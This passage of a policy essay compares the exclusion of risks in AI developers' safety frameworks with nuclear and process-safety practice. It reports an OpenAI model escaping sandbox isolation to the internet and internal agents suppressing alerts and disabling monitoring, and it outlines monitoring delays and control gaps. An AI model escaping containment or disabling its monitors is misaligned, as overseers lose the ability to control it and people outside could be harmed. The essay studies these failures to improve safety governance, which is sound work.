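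Foreseeing a type of accident is different from knowing that a particular test will cause one. The 2025 text does not show that the staff who ran the test expected an escape, and Pachocki's account suggests they did not. If Bonta can prove that the staff had seen earlier escapes, his case will be much stronger.

### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed the work case by case before letting it resume. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold.

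OpenAI rebuilt the isolation so that one compromised program or service should not be enough to give a model unauthorised access to the internet. This resembles the single-failure criterion for reactors and has the same weakness, because a flaw shared by two barriers can let a model through both. Unlike a reactor pipe, a model may also search for such a flaw.

OpenAI also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough systems. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

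The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour after detection even if staff meet both targets. IT之家 reports that OpenAI later built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is a clear improvement, but it shortens only the last step, and most of the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

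The September incident led to a broader halt, in which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes defence in depth from training to release. According to IT之家's summary, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and it now trains them in environments that are not connected to the live internet.

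Monitoring has also shown weaknesses. According to the Associated Press, the state's lawsuit cites an October report from OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is what OpenAI calls "undermining safeguards", which is still a Research Category in its published framework.

OpenAI has also given more outsiders access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models, training data and monitoring. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of firms but objects that they will not get the same access as employees, which OpenAI's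 chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Apollo's six-person team has four months for its work and can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still has the team that applies the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, the month of the incident. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

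OpenAI also had a reason to revise the framework before the end of the year, because in 2025 it had expected to update the text before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out that level in cybersecurity for Astra, a new model that was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for proof, a cautious approach to uncertainty much like the NRC's draft rule of classifying an event by the upper bound on its frequency. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model in a post called *Path to Astra*, and two days later it began releasing the model.

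On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, and in September it said it was working on a framework for safety documentation during training. No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December 2026. While it rewrites the rules, OpenAI has at least put interim protections in place, which TEPCO failed to do while it waited for its tsunami review. But the published criteria, Research Categories and deployment triggers are still those of April 2025, so outsiders cannot yet check whether the new practices are binding or which risks they cover.

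## Whether the precedent supports excluding AI risks

OpenAI does not defend its exclusions by pointing to reactors or chemical plants, but other people can. Their argument would run roughly as follows:

1. No organisation can prepare for every conceivable event.
2. Nuclear and process engineers set some events aside, and this is acceptable.
3. The tests in AI developers' frameworks do the same job as the tests those engineers use.
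4. The conditions that make the practice acceptable in nuclear and process safety also hold for AI.
5. Therefore AI developers may exclude risks in the same way.

Several researchers have proposed that AI developers write safety cases because nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries use them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this is a good reason only if the techniques behind those safety cases carry over as well. If developers adopt little more than the name, the older industries' experience is irrelevant. The same applies to exclusions, because a developer who follows these industries in leaving risks out also needs whatever made it safe for them to do so.

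Premise 1 is true, but it shows only that every developer will leave something out. The same reasoning would justify omitting a likely disaster as much as an absurd one.

Premise 2 is true in a limited sense. American reactor designers set aside long blackouts and failed shutdowns, but plant owners still had to install equipment for both. Some accidents that engineers had set aside later happened. Under the NRC's draft guide, only events below the lowest cut-off would bring no duties at all. Premise 2 therefore supports the conclusion only if "in the same way" includes the duties that continue for other excluded events, and developers would then have much less freedom than they might want.

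### A causal pathway is not a frequency

Premise 3 is about the tests themselves. OpenAI and Meta ask whether someone can describe a route from a model to severe harm, whereas a reactor designer with a frequency cut-off asks how often the harm would happen. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies across the industry seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues warn that this can make a framework too strict, since criminals may have no access to the model, or society may have improved its defences.

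*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same practice. It adds that any particular strength of safeguard is hard to justify when a company hasn't tied its threshold to a concrete chain of events.

The pathway test therefore admits some risks that a frequency cut-off would exclude. In an invented example, a model could help someone cause an epidemic only if a trained virologist, a rare pathogen and an unguarded laboratory came together, which happens once in ten million years. This risk would pass the pathway test because the pathway is clear, but its frequency of 10⁻⁷ per year would fall below the NRC's draft cut-off.

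A frequency test can also catch risks that the pathway test would miss. If two diesel generators fail together once in 500 tests, analysts can put that rate into a risk assessment before anyone knows the cause. An AI developer may likewise have a good count of the times its model did something strange, even if its staff can't explain the incidents or describe how they would lead to a catastrophe.

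OpenAI's other criteria probably exclude more risks than plausibility does, and its "measurable" criterion has the opposite effect from the nuclear rule when a risk is poorly understood. Under the NRC's draft guide, an event that analysts know little about stays on the list because the upper bound on its frequency is high. But a capability that nobody can yet test well fails OpenAI's criterion and stays out of the Tracked Categories.

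The "net new" criterion has a better precedent. Koessler and colleagues note that the NRC compared nuclear power with coal when it chose an acceptable level of risk, and Ziosi and colleagues cite a European transport rule that a new system must add no more risk than existing ones. But in both cases the comparison limits how dangerous a technology may be, and does not give designers a reason to leave out a particular accident. Ziosi and colleagues also report that AI developers use different baselines for their models, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each company uses the others as its baseline, the total risk can rise without any company exceeding its own limit.

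Premise 3 is therefore only partly true. The pathway test resembles the early step in which engineers identify scenarios, and is a fairly lenient version of it. But the criteria that account for most exclusions have no close counterpart in the nuclear rules.

### Operating data and a stable design

Nuclear engineers have measured how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and they can check their predictions against a long operating record, although that record cannot confirm the lowest frequencies they predict.

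AI developers have much less evidence to work from. Koessler and colleagues found little data from past incidents, so estimates had to come mostly from models and expert judgement. Incident databases now exist, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that many rely on voluntary reports, which may cover the incidents that attracted the most attention and miss more serious ones. Many safeguards are also too new to have a record in real use.

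A defender could reply that a popular AI model gets more use in a day than a reactor gets in its lifetime. This helps less than one might expect. By the rule of thumb for events that have never happened, a model that has been in service for half a year without causing a catastrophe probably causes fewer than

3 / 0.5 = 6 catastrophes per year.

The answer is the same whether the model has a million users or a billion, as long as the number of users stays constant, because the total number of catastrophes it causes is what matters to the public. Heavy use does reveal small, frequent failures that may warn of larger ones, so Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to record these near misses.

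Old data are also less useful when the design keeps changing. A reactor keeps much the same core, pumps and buildings for decades, while an AI developer may replace a model within months. In the meantime, customers connect the model to new tools. Ziosi and colleagues point out that tests can understate what a model will later do, because testers may give it less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its users will.

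Khlaaf's more basic objection is that software does not fail at random, which implies that measuring failure rates is the wrong way to assess it. That implication seems slightly too strong. If one request in a million triggers a fault and users send ten million requests a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day, and engineers can measure that rate. But the measurement holds only for one version of the model and one pattern of use.

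Khlaaf's remedy would deal with part of this problem. She wants developers to define an operating envelope, which general-purpose models lack. Engineers of self-driving cars call this an operational design domain, and a car's might be dry motorways in daylight. A developer that defined one for a medical chatbot could collect failure data that stayed relevant for longer, and could give reasons for excluding hazards that arise only outside the domain. It would then have to keep people from using the chatbot beyond those limits, which is much harder with a model sold for almost any purpose.

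### Limits on the possible harm

Bounding was possible in nuclear and process safety because engineers can often set an upper limit on the harm. A tank that holds 50 tonnes of toxic gas can release at most 50 tonnes, and a reactor core contains a known amount of radioactive iodine.

Bloomfield and Rushby would like AI developers to try something similar by defining worst-case events severe enough to cover the lesser ones, but they doubt it will be easy. Events at a reactor vary in several ways, such as flood height or earthquake force, while AI applications may vary in so many ways that no manageable list would cover them. Hardware sets some limit, since every running copy of a model needs computing power, but this limit is hard to convert into a maximum number of deaths.

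Harm from AI also has no obvious geographical limit. The American safety goals for reactors count harm within a fixed distance of the plant. Koessler and colleagues think a threshold for AI may have to count harm worldwide, because developers provide their services globally.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks from AI may also become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale. They therefore want developers to analyse representative uses as well as the worst cases. This departs from the bounding approach, which saved reactor designers much work.

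### Independent protections

Defence in depth makes a mistaken exclusion less dangerous. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) finds that the fields that rely on layered protection are ones where failure has severe consequences, the systems are complex, and people are unsure what will go wrong. AI clearly fits this description, so it needs layers too, but AI developers may not have layers that fail independently.

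Even nuclear weapons designers found it hard to make safety mechanisms independent of one another. Ee and colleagues describe how an American bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. The crash alone defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

Bloomfield and Rushby complained that AI developers did not discuss layered protection in their frameworks and relied on adjusting the model itself, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They want developers to add a guard, a separate and simpler component that checks what the main system does and can be tested thoroughly. A reactor's protection system works this way. It monitors a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature and flow, and doesn't need to track everything happening in the core.

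Their complaint is now partly out of date, since OpenAI strengthened both isolation and monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. But agents inside the company were later able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so the layers were not fully independent of the agents they were meant to control. Guards also suit some risks better than others. A simple program can check whether a model has opened a network connection, but no equivalent of a pressure gauge shows whether a conversation has become manipulative.

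### A hazard that adapts

Unlike floods or corroded pipes, criminals using an AI model may look for the scenarios that its developers excluded, and so may a capable model that is trying to get around its restrictions. Ziosi and colleagues add that increasingly capable systems might make developers' tests of them less accurate. A published list of exclusions could even help an attacker choose a method, although it would need to be more detailed than the lists in current frameworks.

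This condition fails for much of what AI developers worry about. For those risks, the better nuclear precedent is the design basis threat. The NRC left some attacks out of it mainly because it considered them the government's responsibility, not because it had calculated that they were rare. A reactor-style argument that excludes an AI risk for being rare therefore relies on a method that the NRC does not use for deliberate attacks.

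### Approval by an outside body

Reactor owners need a regulator's approval for their design basis, but in process safety, a team at a chemical plant may dismiss a scenario without seeking approval. British safety reports and the American worst-case rule set some limits on this.

AI developers still write and apply their own criteria. The European code of practice and California's law now limit this freedom by listing risks that developers must address. But a developer that considers a risk outside those lists can generally drop it without anyone's consent.

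Outside assessors can help, although not all of them are independent. According to Ziosi and colleagues, studies of early AI audits found that many supposedly external assessments were hybrids, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what the assessor would examine, and sometimes could veto the publication of bad results. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research does allow Apollo to publish unfavourable findings. However, Apollo's job is to examine models and monitoring, not to approve the list of risks that a framework covers.

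Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also expect companies to be tempted to produce low risk estimates if they have to meet a strict threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise treat the question as social and political, because some people bear the risk while others get the benefit. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the safety regulator to publish an explanation of how it decides which risks are tolerable.

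Premise 4 therefore does not hold for AI in 2026. Adaptive hazards and the lack of a limit on harm are the most serious differences from nuclear and process safety, because more experience won't remove them. Developers could gradually improve their data and their independent protections, and governments could require outside approval fairly soon if they wanted to.

### What researchers think carries over

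AI developers can still learn from nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works regularly acknowledge differences between the fields, including the speed of AI progress, the dominant role of private companies, and the difficulty of monitoring software compared with uranium. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it provides concepts and cautionary examples of failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. A rough similarity between the fields is enough for these uses, but not for copying a policy directly.

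The five-step argument is an attempt at direct copying, so it is the kind of analogy that the differences damage most. It is also unusual. In the works on domestic safety regulation, the lessons that Hatz reports are nearly all additional duties for developers or regulators, such as showing in advance that risks stay below a threshold, submitting to a single strong regulator, and reporting incidents. (Limits on liability, which nuclear operators enjoy, are an exception.)

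Researchers disagree more about numerical risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues would eventually like similar thresholds for AI, but they think risk estimates are currently too unreliable to settle a decision. They recommend that companies define an acceptable level of risk, use it to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities.

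Other researchers have begun to build the risk models this would require. Ziosi and colleagues describe 2025 work by Wisakanto and others that adapts probabilistic methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering. Analysts trace pathways forwards from a model's capabilities and backwards from possible harms, and account for how a risk could grow as it spreads through society. A separate group has produced nine models of cyberattack risk, using expert judgment and test results to estimate the probability of each step. Ziosi and colleagues consider this work promising but at an early stage. They doubt anyone can yet show that such models are complete, and there is no relevant historical data on loss of control to put into them.

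Khlaaf's criticism of failure rates seems to conflict with this work, but the disagreement matters less if analysts use the numbers only to compare options. Even if every estimate may be wrong by a factor of 100, a developer could use a model to see that better isolation would reduce a risk more than another filter would, provided that the errors affect both options similarly. The developer could not use it to show that a risk is below one in a million. Two of the inventors of layer of protection analysis give chemical companies much the same advice. Numerical risk assessment may therefore be useful for AI well before it can justify excluding any risk.

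Aviation gives a further reason for caution about exclusions, because engineers there still make mistakes in deciding what to guard against, even with excellent data. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. They also observe that the international commitments on AI safety made in Seoul in 2024 give no reasons for their choice of hazards.

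### Three replies from defenders

Defenders of excluding AI risks can fairly point out that the AEC also lacked good data in 1962, so screening does not always require statistics. But the AEC made up for this by requiring distance from towns and extra caution with unproven designs. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping a new type of model offline, or giving it to only a few users, until there is more evidence. The 1962 precedent supports extra caution where experience is lacking, so it is a poor defence for setting a risk aside because nobody can measure it.

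Another reply is that a company can revise a framework in days, while a reactor owner who has underestimated a flood has to rebuild a wall. This flexibility is an advantage, given that the NRC took 13 years to turn the *Reactor Safety Study*'s warning about blackouts into a rule. But it helps only if companies use it, and OpenAI seems not to have revised its published criteria since April 2025, despite the Hugging Face incident. Companies can also remove a risk from a framework as quickly as they can add one. And a revision comes too late for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are already public, a problem for which Hatz's review finds no direct nuclear parallel.

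The most persuasive reply is that a risk missing from the framework may still fall under another company policy or the law. Koessler and colleagues accept a version of this, arguing that a developer can't be responsible for every consequence of a general-purpose technology and that it matters whether someone else can intervene effectively later. For example, if a firm uses a developer's model to build a tool for screening job applicants, a regulator can hold that firm to account for discrimination. The case for including a risk in the developer's own framework is strongest when one event could do enormous harm and there is no such firm between the developer and the harm.

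Existing law may also cover risks that the frameworks exclude. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if everyone in an industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. An AI developer may therefore be liable for a risk even if all its competitors also exclude it.

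However, liability mainly compensates people after the harm, and only up to the money available. Kierans and colleagues note that American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it, which does not limit the damage. The reply therefore works best for harms that have an identifiable culprit and are small enough for a court to remedy. For a catastrophe, someone defending the exclusion would need to name the body that will prevent it, as the NRC could for hijacked airliners.

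### Excluding harmful manipulation in two ways

Manipulation is a useful test because OpenAI and Google DeepMind have treated it differently. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues still listed persuasion among the capabilities that company policies covered.

Suppose a developer applies criteria like OpenAI's to a model that could help someone swing an election. (This is a reconstruction of how such criteria could work. OpenAI's published reasons for removing persuasion were briefer.) The risk is plausible because the pathway is easy to describe. An organiser has the model write to millions of voters individually, answer their replies and keep adjusting its arguments.

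Manipulation then has difficulty meeting the other criteria. Staff can measure whether a conversation changes a volunteer's opinion, but the result may be a poor predictor of what happens in an election. The harm does not consist of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Propaganda was widely available in 2021, and voters can remove a bad government at the next election. The framework therefore excludes manipulation. The developer may still ban political campaigning in its terms of use, but the framework requires nothing further.

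Some simple arithmetic shows how this reasoning could go wrong. Suppose the model talks to 20 million voters and changes one vote in 1,000. That is

20,000,000 × 0.001 = 20,000 votes,

which can decide a close election. In a laboratory test with 500 volunteers, the same effect would change half a vote on average, and the testers would almost certainly miss it. The developer would then have a negative test result for a model that could change who governs a country.

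The result also depends heavily on how the developer defines severity. In an example risk assessment for a language model, Khlaaf rates manipulation as "critical" if it may cause physical or mental injuries to several people. On that scale, manipulation could rank as a serious risk without evidence that it would kill thousands.

Suppose the developer had to follow rules modelled on those for reactors. It could not dismiss manipulation as too rare, because nobody could show that manipulation would be extremely rare even on a pessimistic estimate. At most, it could treat manipulation like an accident beyond the design basis. No threshold for manipulation would then block a release, but the developer would still have some continuing duties. The table below is an invented example, figures included, of what the record of that decision might contain. It does not describe any company's or regulator's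 rules.

| Part of the record | Illustrative entry | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | Current tests cannot predict effects on an election, so any release threshold would be arbitrary. The best and most pessimistic estimates of harm are attached. | A screened scenario with its reasoning on file |
| Continuing duties | Limit automated mass messaging, search for coordinated campaigns, and publish the findings twice a year. | Equipment for blackouts and failed shutdowns |
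| Help from others | A named election authority has agreed to act on warnings, and both sides practise this once a year. | The NRC's arrangements for aircraft attacks |
| Trigger for reconsideration | Reopen the decision within 30 days if a controlled trial finds that the model changes one vote in 50, or if a campaign reaches a million people. Reopen it after a year in any case. | New flood and earthquake estimates after Fukushima |
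| Person responsible | A named executive accepts the remaining risk. | The "risk owner" that Feakins and colleagues describe |
| Outside approval | A regulator reads the record, including any objections from staff, and can refuse the exclusion. | A reactor licence |

The trigger includes the size of a campaign because detecting one changed vote in 1,000 would require an impractically large trial. The entry on help from others responds to OpenAI's argument that many problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions. Under these rules, the developer would have to say who will provide those solutions and check that the providers are able to.

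Under both versions, the developer can release its model without passing a test for manipulation. The second version costs more and takes longer, and a regulator might refuse permission for mistaken reasons, but outsiders can see why the developer left the risk out and what would change its mind. OpenAI's current position is somewhere between the two, because manipulation appears in its governance framework without any published tiers.

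Paperwork can also become a substitute for safety. Feakins and colleagues use "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what a company had already decided to do. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formally correct procedures. They want AI developers to document their trade-offs and the reasons for them, but such records are not enough.

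Japan's rule on blackouts had a written reason and official approval, and it was still wrong. It did not require plants to prepare for a long blackout anyway, and it set no trigger for reopening the decision. In the manipulation example, too, the continuing duties and the trigger probably matter more than the regulator's approval.
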